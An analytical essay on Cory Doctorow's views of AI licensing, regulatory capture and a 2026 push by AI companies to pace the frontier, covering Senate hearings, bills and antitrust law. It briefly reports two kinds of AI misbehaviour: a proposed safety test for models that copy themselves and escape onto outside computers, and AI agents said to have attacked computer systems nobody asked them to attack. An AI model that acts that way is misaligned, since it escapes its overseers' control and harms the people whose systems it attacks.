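# Cory Doctorow on AI regulation, licensing and regulatory capture

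## What did Sam Altman ask the Senate for in 2023, and what became of it?

Cory Doctorow is a novelist and campaigner against technology monopolies who has long worked with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. He writes the newsletter *Pluralistic*, and his books include *The Internet Con* (2023) and *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (2026). He argues that the rules the largest AI companies request for themselves tend to protect them from competitors. He would rather governments use antitrust, the American name for competition law, which forbids cartels, monopolising conduct and harmful mergers.

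A proposal to license AI is the obvious test case for that view. A licence here means a government permit that a company needs to build or release certain AI models, and that the government can withdraw. The models at issue are frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. A handful of incumbents (companies already established in a market) make nearly all of them. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of one incumbent, OpenAI, asked the US Senate for a licensing regime.

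### The hearing of 16 May 2023

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee about six months after his company released ChatGPT. He testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of the industry's methods. In his opening statement, Altman suggested licensing and testing requirements for the "development and release" of models above some threshold of capability, according to the transcript that Hendrix (2023) published the same day. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large corporations ever coming to the committee to plead for regulation.

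Altman gave details when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific rules. He first proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. He also wanted a set of safety tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Finally, he asked for audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. In a good-humoured exchange, Kennedy then asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules himself. Altman, whose own company would have needed a licence, said he loved his current job and offered to send recommendations of people who could do it.

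Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman where the threshold for licensing should be. Altman said the easiest measure was compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. He thought a list of capabilities would be more accurate but harder to write. When Ossoff pressed him, he named the ability to manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create novel biological agents. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he was thinking of models approaching artificial general intelligence, and that the models of 2023 did not need a licensing agency.

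He also said more than once that small companies, independent researchers and open-source projects should be able to continue under lighter rules, and that the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading developers. He did not promise the smaller groups a complete exemption, since a smaller model can still do great harm. When Senator Cory Booker asked about corporate concentration, Altman replied that only a small number of companies would be able to train true frontier models. He said this had dangers but also benefits, because a regulator would have fewer developers to watch.

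Senator Josh Hawley raised that spring's open letter, which had called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Altman did not want a pause. He thought the letter framed the issue wrongly, and he preferred standards and audits to a pause of fixed length.

### How a licence would work

No witness set out a procedure. Put together, though, the answers describe something like this:

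1. A developer plans a training run and estimates the compute. If the figure is above the legal threshold, the developer applies to the agency before starting.
2. Once the model exists, the developer tests it against the agency's list of dangerous capabilities.
3. Outside auditors check the results and report whether the model meets the standard.
4. The agency grants or refuses permission to release.
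5. After release the agency keeps watching. Marcus wanted it to have the authority to call products back, and Senator Lindsey Graham wanted it to be able to revoke the licence, so that a careless company could be "taken out of business". Altman agreed that an agency should have that power.

The threshold is hard to set because nobody can measure what a model can do before it is trained. The capability list that Altman preferred can therefore govern release, but to decide who needs permission to train, the agency needs a proxy such as compute, and the right compute threshold changes as algorithms improve. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 100 units of compute today, and better algorithms reduce that to 25. If the agency leaves its threshold at 100, it misses dangerous models, but if it lowers the threshold to 25, it starts to catch the smaller companies that the law was supposed to leave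 alone. Altman acknowledged that the number would have to change. His assurance to small developers therefore holds only as long as dangerous capabilities require a lot of compute.

Revoking a licence raises a similar problem. OpenAI runs its models on servers it controls and sells access to them, so it can switch a model off if it loses its licence. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer can't retrieve those copies. Requiring a licence that the government can effectively revoke would therefore probably rule out open release for models above the threshold, whether or not that was the intention.

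OpenAI would have found all this fairly easy to comply with. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) reported that the company had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4 before release, brought in outside experts to attack it, and arranged for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, to examine whether the model could carry out certain actions autonomously. OpenAI shared the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft. At the hearing, Altman said he wanted to build on the standards OpenAI had already used for GPT-4. Even if OpenAI recommended these tests because it had thought hard about testing and believed in them, it already had much of what it needed to comply with the rule it was proposing, and a new entrant would have had to build that from nothing.

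### The case for a licence

Several senators liked the idea, mostly for their own reasons. Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where a commission governs reactor design and licenses each plant. He also thought an agency could be "more nimble and smarter than Congress". Senator Peter Welch had come to believe that Congress could not keep up with technology, and he pointed to the commissions that earlier Congresses created for the railways and Wall Street. The law firm Pillsbury listed Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker as supporters of a federal AI agency.

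Marcus gave the most developed version, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medicines before they go on sale. A developer would have to make a safety case showing why the benefits of its product outweigh the harms, and qualified outside scientists would judge it. This moves the burden of proof from the public, who would otherwise have to show that a product did damage, to the company, which would have to show beforehand that it probably won't.

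As an alternative, Hawley proposed a federal right for anyone harmed by generative AI to sue the developer. He argued that the threat of a very large judgment would make developers take more care. Marcus wanted to keep lawsuits as an option, but he warned that litigation can last a decade or more and that existing law has gaps. I think the disagreement depends on what sort of harm one expects.

Damages work tolerably well when the injury is limited and the victim survives to claim them, but they work badly for something like a pathogen that a model helped design, because any payment comes too late. That is the best argument for requiring permission in advance, and it holds whatever Altman's motives were.

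### The first objections

Some witnesses and senators raised doubts at the hearing itself. Montgomery said IBM wanted "precision regulation", with strict rules for high-risk uses of AI and no new agency for the technology itself, although she conceded that some tools might need a licence. Hawley said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". Marcus, who favoured licensing, raised the same danger when Welch asked what could go wrong. He said the government might appear to act while the burden of the rules kept out "the little players". Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, warned that rules can help large companies grow larger, and that the companies would "run circles around" an agency without money and scientific expertise.

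Outside critics were blunter. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, said requiring a licence to train models would be like requiring one to write code, and would concentrate power further. He had a commercial interest too, since his business depends on people being free to publish models. The technology-policy blog Techdirt argued that Altman wanted the government to build him a moat against competitors.

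In June 2023, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a different argument, one that does not assume bad faith. They argued that licensing would not work because the knowledge needed to train models was already widespread and the cost was falling, so a government could not keep capable models out of the wrong hands for long. They also argued that licensing would leave society dependent on a few companies' models, so a flaw in one would spread everywhere. A supporter of licences can answer that delay is useful even when prevention fails, particularly for the most capable models, which are still expensive to train. How useful it is depends on how quickly the cost of a given capability falls, which is also what makes the compute threshold drift.

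### From the hearing to December 2026

On the day of the hearing, Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping AI rules, and no licensing law followed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes OpenAI's open advocacy of licensing as part of an earlier political moment. The federal government had since grown worried about overregulation and was opposing states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. The remaining agreement was on a milder requirement that developers adopt and publish safety frameworks.

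Altman's position shifted as well. On 8 May 2025 he testified before the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, asked what a heavy-handed system of prior approval would do to America's position in the AI race. Altman said it would be disastrous. The question was loaded, and someone who favours a light licence could consistently reject a heavy one. Still, Altman did not defend the idea of permission before release, which he had volunteered in 2023. He had already told Welch at the first hearing that regulation might slow American industry and let China advance faster, but he described this then as a risk to manage while setting up the agency.

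By the autumn of 2026 the companies were asking for rules again. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, where many of them are based, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that he was glad the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". The same month Senator Bernie Sanders went much further, with a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

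Three other proposals are closer to what the senators discussed in 2023. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them in early December in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Control over release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
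| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy), a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards; the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan), revised in November 2026 | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to Altman's original request. Its reliance on outside verifiers resembles the independent audits that Altman described to Kennedy. Hashim and colleagues call it a "full-on licensing regime" and say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, the practical choice in late 2026 is partly between approval under a statute and approval at the White House's discretion, a choice the 2023 witnesses did not face.

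The SAFE AI Act is stricter in other ways. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, combining part of Hawley's alternative with the power to block a release. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain capability. Most of its measures would start after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

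None of the three proposals is law, and only the SAFE AI Act currently has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate in November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which probably improves the prospects for some version of the bills. But any bill that the old Congress doesn't pass will lapse when the new members take their seats in January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

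## How does Doctorow explain regulatory capture, and what follows for AI licences?

At the 2023 hearing, Hawley, Marcus and Blumenthal all worried that AI companies might end up steering whatever agency Congress created to control them. This is usually called regulatory capture, where companies bend their regulator to their own interest, often against competitors. *Beyond Revolving Doors and Against Regulatory Nihilism*, an essay Doctorow wrote in June 2022, almost a year before Altman testified, explains most fully when and why he thinks it happens. The essay is about internet providers and doesn't discuss AI, so applying it to AI licences requires some inference.

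### Why a concentrated industry captures its regulator

Doctorow starts with the number of companies in the industry, and the rest follows more or less in order:

1. A handful of companies can agree on what to ask the government for. A hundred mid-sized ones usually can't, because a rule that helps half of them hurts the other half.
2. A handful of companies can also avoid competing with each other. They charge more than a competitive market would allow, and the extra profit pays for campaign donations, lobbyists and friendly think tanks.
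3. The regulator has too little money and too few staff to check what the companies tell it. In a competitive industry rivals would do part of this work for free, because each gains by exposing the others' false claims.
4. Most people who understand a concentrated industry well have worked for one of the companies in it. The regulator's leaders therefore tend to come from the industry, and they can hope for well-paid jobs there afterwards.

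Doctorow made the first point more briefly in On the Media's *Regulate Me*, a radio programme broadcast in the week of Altman's hearing. When the host suggested that technology companies lobby well because they are rich, he corrected her: "It's that they're rich and united." In the early 2000s, he said, the industry was about 150 squabbling companies that told lawmakers contradictory stories.

### The repeal of net neutrality

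His main example is net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider should deliver whatever its customer requests as quickly and reliably as it can. Without such a rule, a provider can charge websites for priority and slow down those that don't pay. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, adopted net neutrality rules in 2015. It repealed them in 2017 under a new chairman, Ajit Pai, who had been a lawyer at Verizon, one of the largest providers.

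The FCC had to ask for public comments first. After the comedian John Oliver urged his viewers to write in, about 1.6 million people defended the rules and the commission's website crashed. The FCC blamed a hacking attack and later admitted there hadn't been one. When it reopened the site, it received 22 million comments, including some in the names of dead people and two in the names of sitting senators who denied sending them. New York's attorney general traced millions of fakes to firms working for the broadband industry. The large phone and cable companies all told the FCC the same thing. A few small local providers sent in careful evidence for the other side, but the FCC didn't have the staff to test the competing claims. Pai later became a partner in a private equity firm that buys up internet providers.

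Doctorow gets one detail wrong when he writes that the suspicious comments all opposed net neutrality. The attorney general's 2021 report also found more than nine million fake comments in favour of it, most of them from a single college student.

Tom Wheeler, the FCC chairman who brought in the 2015 rules, is a bigger problem for the theory. Doctorow mentions Wheeler, a former cable lobbyist, to show that even good regulators come from the industry. But Wheeler ran much the same agency as Pai and faced the same few companies, with the same profits, and he did the opposite. Concentration can't explain the difference, and the obvious candidate is the presidential election in between. A National Review writer had a related doubt about a newspaper column in which Doctorow hoped that antitrust would leave the technology giants with "less lobbying capital". The writer called the column "very silly"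 and was sceptical of the common belief that spending on lobbying explains politics. The theory does better at explaining why the providers had money and a single agreed position ready when a sympathetic chairman arrived.

The repeal is also an awkward model for AI licences, because the providers wanted to remove a rule and Altman was asking for one. Another case in the same essay fits better, because the industry was using the law to keep a competitor out. Eighteen states had banned cities from building their own broadband networks, even in places with no private provider, and Pai withdrew the FCC's objection to such laws. Doctorow had already described the general pattern in *Big Tech* (2018), a column for the science-fiction magazine *Locus*. He wrote that a monopolist's first choice is no regulation, and its close second is a lot of regulation that no competitor could possibly comply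 with.

### Public choice theory and the referee

Doctorow credits public choice theorists, whom he dislikes, with popularising the idea of regulatory capture. Public choice theory is a school of economics that explains government action by the self-interest of officials, voters and lobbies. They argue that companies often have far more at stake in a rule than any member of the public does. Suppose a rule costs each of 300 million people one dollar a year and brings $60 million a year to each of five companies. Nobody will give up an afternoon to save a dollar, but each company would pay a great deal to keep the rule. On this account, giving the regulator more power only makes it more worth capturing. In Doctorow's telling, public choice economists conclude that the only cure is to abolish regulators. *Podcasting "Regulatory Capture"*, his follow-up from the same month, puts this more carefully,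 saying that they want to abolish as many as possible.

He answers that the public cared a lot about net neutrality and lost anyway. A public choice economist could reply that writing a comment takes five minutes, while the companies put in years of work and a lot of money. This is the imbalance the theory predicts.

Doctorow's other, stronger answer is that the FCC was too weak to stop the mergers that created the broadband monopolies, and weak agencies are easier to capture than strong ones. If one team has bribed the referee, he says, removing the referee won't make that team play fair. He would rather keep companies too small to capture their regulators and make officials fear voters more than lobbyists.

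Many opponents of AI licences share his diagnosis but reject that remedy. *Beware Calls for AI Regulation*, published by the free-market economics site EconLib, treated Altman's proposed tests and licences as barriers to entry and described regulation in general as a less ambitious form of central planning. Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* pointed out that it is easy for a company that already has billions of dollars behind it to advocate licensing.

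The libertarian magazine Reason compared Microsoft and Google to bootleggers, after an old story in which Baptists support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales out of conviction and bootleggers support it because it is good for business. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had defended AI licences by comparing them to driving licences, which people have to earn and can lose. Doctorow would probably agree with these critics about what incumbents stand to gain. They would disagree about net neutrality, which Nick Gillespie dismisses as a useless experiment in Reason's *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026).

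### What Doctorow has said about AI rules

There is no known article or interview in which Doctorow discusses Altman's licence by name. He blogs almost daily, so he may well have mentioned it somewhere, but he didn't take some obvious opportunities to do so. *Regulate Me*, for example, covered the hearing with the journalist Will Oremus and featured Doctorow only in a segment on the decline of online platforms.

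Four weeks later, on 14 June 2023, he recorded *The Cory Doctorow Interview* for Gaslit Nation. The hosts asked how afraid of AI people should be. He talked about employers replacing workers, and about copyright. He called the idea that a language model might wake up and destroy everyone "nonsense". He thought its promoters were distracting attention from harm their products already did, for example in decisions about loans and parole.

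In the interview, from the summer of 2023, Doctorow was already arguing that a different rule meant to restrain AI could hand the market to the largest companies. Some artists wanted the law to require their permission before a company could train a model on their work. Doctorow thought this would backfire because large employers would make artists sign away the new right as a condition of getting work, as game studios were already doing with voice actors. The biggest companies would then hold enough material to train good models, and their smaller competitors would go out of business.

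His later remarks on AI policy also do not address licences. In *Meta's new top EU regulator is contractually prohibited from saying mean things about Meta* (late 2025), he used David Sacks as an example of blatant capture, because Sacks was directing AI policy for President Trump while holding stock in companies that could benefit from it. In *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026), he argued that a halt to superintelligence would free the leading companies from having to compete.

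Applying his theory to licences is therefore an inference, but a short one. In a 2019 column for *The Economist*, *Regulating Big Tech makes them stronger, so they need competition instead*, Doctorow reviewed a year of new internet rules on privacy, sex trafficking, copyright and terrorist content. YouTube's copyright filter had cost $100 million to build and maintain, and it still didn't satisfy the new European directive. He argued that a few hundred million dollars in compliance costs is a bargain for a giant that no longer has to fear a rival, and called the result a "Perpetual Internet Domination Licence". He added that a government that relies on the giants to police the internet can't break them up. An agency that had licensed only three or four AI developers might also be reluctant to revoke a licence, particularly if other parts of the government used the models.

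The conditions in his theory fit AI unevenly. There are few frontier developers, but in 2023 they and their allies disagreed, with IBM telling the same hearing that it wanted no new agency. By July 2026 they were closer to agreement. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported that Altman now wanted an American-led international body to certify companies and safety standards. Axios observed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for a complex certification process, which startups and open-source developers would find much harder.

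Monopoly profit is the part of Doctorow's theory that fits AI companies least well. He says that they lose money and that their customers can very easily switch to a rival. If so, their lobbying money must come from investors, or from older businesses such as Google's advertising, and competition among AI developers would do less to reduce it than his theory implies.

Doctorow's theory also doesn't rule out licences in principle. He cites food and medicines as examples of regulation that works, and Boeing as an example of what happens without it. Boeing was allowed to certify its own 737 Max before two of the planes crashed and killed hundreds of people. Certifying an aircraft means getting the government's permission before selling it, much like the licence Altman described. So, judging by Doctorow's own examples, prior approval can save lives if the agency can check the product for itself.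 His theory gives reasons to doubt that an AI agency could do this as long as the industry stays this concentrated.

### What a fixed cost does to small companies

Mark Zuckerberg conceded in 2018, as Gillespie recalls in Reason, that a larger company "inherently just has the resources" to follow more rules and that a smaller one might struggle. To illustrate the size of the effect with an invented example (not Doctorow's), suppose that evaluations, audits and legal work for a licence cost every developer $20 million a year, whatever its size, and that Congress might exempt companies with revenue below $500 million.

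| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost with the exemption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50 million | 40% | nothing |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $50 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% |

Without the exemption, the rule would probably put the smallest company out of business. The exemption fully protects that company but doesn't help the one at $600 million, which still pays over 80 times the giant's rate. The mid-sized company is the most likely to become a serious rival.

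The exemption also gives companies a reason to stay small. If a developer keeps 10% of its revenue as profit, it earns just under $50 million a year just below the threshold. Once it crosses the threshold, it has to reach $700 million in revenue before it earns $50 million again. Congress could weaken this incentive by phasing the cost in, or by charging fees in proportion to revenue and using them to pay for the tests.

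This calculation is harder to apply to real AI companies, because a startup with hardly any revenue can have a billion dollars from investors, which would make $20 million a minor expense.

A rule can also fall harder on small companies because nobody enforces it against large ones. In *Regulating, fast and slow* (2026) Doctorow says that only small companies obey the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. The American giants base themselves in Ireland, which in his account won't enforce the law for fear of losing them. They can break the rules and keep making money while they spend 10 to 15 years in the Irish courts. A licence should be harder to dodge, because a company that needs permission before release loses money for every month it spends arguing. Once the model is on sale, however, delay helps the company again if the agency tries to revoke the licence.

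### Thresholds, registration and the case for a flawed rule

Lawmakers have already tried to spare small developers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by the trade publication The Paypers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same revenue threshold for its main duties and allows 15 days for most incident reports. Neither law requires developers to wait for permission, so complying should cost far less than the $20 million in the example.

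In *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation* (2023), the AI ethics scholar Joanna Bryson criticised OpenAI's preferred threshold, which is based on capability. She quoted the company's wish to spare less capable models "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits", and took the exemption as a sign that OpenAI was hostile to regulation, since most AI products would escape it. Her complaint is nearly the reverse of the free-market objection to the same proposal. Doctorow's 2019 column raises the further worry that exemptions don't always last, since the one for smaller services in the European copyright directive covered only their first few years.

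Revenue is a poor guide to danger, since a small company can build a dangerous model. Compute is a better guide, but the appropriate threshold has shifted, as Altman expected. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. A licence requirement set at 10^26 would have missed them. It might even have helped the incumbent, because a challenger with worse algorithms needs more compute to build an equally capable model, and so could need a licence when the incumbent did not.

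Another option is to replace the licence with a lighter requirement, registration, as the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argued in 2026. A registered developer tells the government who it is and what it is building, and can carry on without waiting for approval. New York has already opened a register for large frontier developers. Registration gives officials information that they would otherwise have to get from lobbyists, and incumbents have little to gain from capturing the process because the registrar can't keep anyone out. For the same reason, registration alone can't stop a dangerous release.

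The Conversation's *How can Congress regulate AI* suggested licensing auditors instead of developers, partly out of concern that the industry would gain too much influence over a new agency. Licensing auditors only helps if they don't depend on the developers for their fees.

Supporters of a full licence can accept most of this and still want one. People who work on the subject already know about the danger, and the journal *AI & Society* published a paper on the capture of AI safety regulation in 2025. The supporters' best reply is that a flawed rule can be better than no rule when the possible harm is extreme. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a licensing regime costs the public $10 billion a year in higher prices and lost competition, but cuts the yearly chance of a $5 trillion disaster by half a percentage point. That reduction is worth $25 billion a year, so the benefit exceeds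 the cost even though the incumbents profit from the licence. If capture weakens the tests until they cut the chance by only a tenth of a point, the benefit falls to $5 billion and the licence does more harm than good.

The answer therefore depends on how badly capture damages the tests themselves. An agency could shut out every newcomer and still examine the remaining companies' models properly. Doctorow would expect it to shut out newcomers and test badly, because the companies that wanted the barrier would also supply the experts and the evidence. He also puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly zero, so he would give almost no weight to preventing one, which is otherwise among the largest possible benefits of licensing. Altman's other example in 2023, a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, doesn't depend on an AI takeover.

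## Why does he say an AI moratorium would protect the largest AI companies?

Doctorow sees almost no chance of an AI takeover, and he thinks the heads of AI companies keep warning about one because the warnings are good for business. Since 2023 he has argued that fear of AI serves as advertising for it, and in September 2026 he added that the same fear could help the companies get permission to stop competing.

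### Doomers, accelerationists and criti-hype

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, who returned within days. Many people explained the affair as a fight between "doomers" and "accelerationists". Doctorow responded to that debate a week later in Pluralistic's *The real AI fight*. Doomers, whom he identifies with the effective altruism movement, fear that language models will become superintelligent and then destroy or enslave humanity. Accelerationists expect the same superintelligence and want to build it faster. Doctorow rejects their shared belief. He says that hoping to create a superior being by adding data and computing power to a next-word predictor is like hoping to get a locomotive by breeding faster and faster horses.

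He borrows the technology writer Molly White's idea that the more important disagreement is between both of these camps and the people who worry about what AI does now. White's examples are hidden low-paid labour, biased algorithms and the erosion of artists' rights, and Doctorow adds a system the insurer Cigna used to deny claims. Like Doctorow in his Gaslit Nation interview, White thinks talk of superintelligence distracts from such harms, and she calls this convenient for anyone who profits from AI today. That's plausible, but neither writer shows that attention to one problem has to reduce attention to the other. An agency with the staff to test a model for dangerous capabilities could test it for bias too.

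Doctorow often calls warnings about superintelligence "criti-hype", a term from the technology scholar Lee Vinsel for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its product but calls the result bad. Someone who warns that a chatbot will soon be clever enough to kill everyone is also telling investors that the product is powerful. In *The AI hype bubble is the new crypto hype bubble* (Pluralistic, March 2023), Doctorow suggested that Altman's professed fear might be a sales pitch of this kind, with Altman as the wise steward of a terribly powerful invention. He also allowed that the fear might be real but have a different cause. Executives nominally run corporations that they can't actually steer, so they may already know what it is like to serve a machine with its own aims.

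"Criti-hype" is a fair criticism of a journalist who repeats a company's claims without checking them. But using the term doesn't establish whether a particular claim is true, and the term doesn't apply to a critic who has checked the claim and found good evidence for it.

### The argument of September 2026

Doctorow published his moratorium argument in his newsletter on 16 September 2026. A version for the news site The Nerve, *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (2026), followed two days later. He first says that the AI companies lose money on every customer and that there is strong evidence they are faking their finances. He then supposes, for the sake of argument, that they are about to make a profit on each customer, so the rest of his case doesn't depend on his accusations about their accounts.

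Doctorow argues that even profitable AI companies would have a problem, because chatbots have very low switching costs, meaning customers lose little money, time or data by moving to a rival. As soon as a competitor releases something better, customers leave, and a company that has already paid for an expensive model has to spend again instead of continuing to earn from it. He calls this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

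A truce could turn a leading AI company's loss into a profit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model costs $10 billion to train and earns $1 billion a month until a rival releases a better one. If the rival does so after six months, the company loses $4 billion. If the leading companies agree to release new models only every 18 months, the same model earns $18 billion, a profit of $8 billion.

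Doctorow sees two obstacles to such a pact. It would be illegal under antitrust law, and it would leave Chinese open-weight models free to compete. In the example, a Chinese developer four months behind would probably catch up long before the 18 months were over. He argues that fear of superintelligence could remove both obstacles. A government that believed in the danger would have to let the companies stop competing, and could also ban the Chinese models.

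He cites three examples as evidence that technology giants want to stop competing: an alleged secret deal between Google and Facebook over online advertising, the more than $20 billion a year that Google pays Apple (in his view to stay out of search), and an old agreement among large technology companies not to recruit each other's engineers. These are decent evidence about Google but little evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, which weren't parties to any of these deals.

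### What the companies asked for

Four days before Doctorow's post, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry slow down (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which had sped up progress since roughly that summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted AI companies to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

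The limits on progress raised the antitrust problem. Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. But Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work on safety.

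"Moratorium" is too strong a word for Amodei's proposal. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI both infeasible and undesirable. But Doctorow's economic point doesn't require a complete halt. In the invented example, stretching the gap between models from six months to twelve turns a $4 billion loss into a $2 billion profit. Amodei himself said one merit of coordination was that companies could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

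The political scientist Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted that Amodei's concern was genuine. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was about to sell shares to the public. Whoever is in front has an obvious reason to want a slowdown, but it is less clear why Altman and Musk, who were behind, would want one. They may all have been tired of the race, as Doctorow thinks. They may also have been worried, and their public statements fit either explanation.

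### How easily do customers leave?

In the newsletter, Doctorow says that "all of OpenAI's best customers" moved to Claude virtually overnight after a major Anthropic release, but in The Nerve he says "scores" of them did. "All" looks like an exaggeration, because the newsletter supports it with a link to a Business Insider article about why one start-up founder switched. Doctorow also asked makers of AI gadgets at the CES electronics show in 2025 what they would do if their chatbot provider raised its prices, and every one told him they could switch with a click.

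That is reasonable evidence for products that send a question to a model and display the answer. It is weaker for a company whose staff have spent a year building agents around one provider's tools, because switching would mean moving stored data and redoing permissions and security reviews. Switching could get harder as more customers work this way, and the AI companies would then be able to escape the race without the government's help.

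This argument is also in some tension with Doctorow's general theory, in which an industry captures its regulator because it is rich and united. The AI companies here are neither, since they are ruining each other and need the government's help to stop. The two could be reconciled if the shared fear of ruin is what unites the companies. But then having only a few companies isn't enough to prevent ruinous competition or ensure profits, and low switching costs can keep even a very concentrated industry competitive for a while. The theory also doesn't predict how openly the companies differed over the waiver.

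### Would a pact be illegal?

Doctorow calls a pact to stop competing "incredibly, fantastically illegal". He is probably close to right about a formal agreement. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm, but they condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output. In a June 2026 article, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead warned that a court might condemn a coordinated pause in the same way.

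Even if the court agreed to weigh benefits, it might not count safety as one. An engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which rests on the assumption that competition is good.

The legal risk depends heavily on how the pause is designed. If each developer decides for itself when to pause, there is no agreement and little risk, but the others can keep developing. In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests the models and triggers the pauses. Felstead thinks this would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. But the features that make a pause work, such as notifying rivals, verifying compliance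 and punishing defectors, are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that an agreement exists.

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini brought such a claim on 18 September 2026, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. According to Huamani, they argued that the executives' public replies to Amodei amounted to an unlawful agreement, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less. They didn't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking for an exemption. They may struggle most to show that several executives who praised the same essay made any commitment, let alone a binding one.

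### Would a government have to grant an exemption?

Doctorow's weakest step is his claim that a government that accepts the risk "must" free the companies from antitrust law. Congress could instead order every frontier developer to stop at a certain level of capability. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring with each other. The consent decree Doctorow names also seems poorly suited, because it is a court-approved settlement of a case against a company and wouldn't ordinarily stop subscribers or state attorneys general from bringing their own cases.

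Most of the specialists who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, although many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One suggestion was the business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company in advance whether it would challenge a plan. A respondent who favoured such letters warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, which is close to Doctorow's worry. Another preferred to regulate frontier AI directly, saying that the developers had shown they wouldn't act safely on their own. The Chamber is a business lobby and quoted its respondents anonymously, but opposition to an exemption for business is unexpected from such a source. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies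 already had more room for joint safety work than the debate suggested.

The government didn't behave as Doctorow feared, at least in September. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a conspiracy. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an antitrust exemption while lobbying for new rules, as Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Hawley told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Trump's refusal doesn't really test Doctorow's claim, because Trump hadn't accepted the danger.

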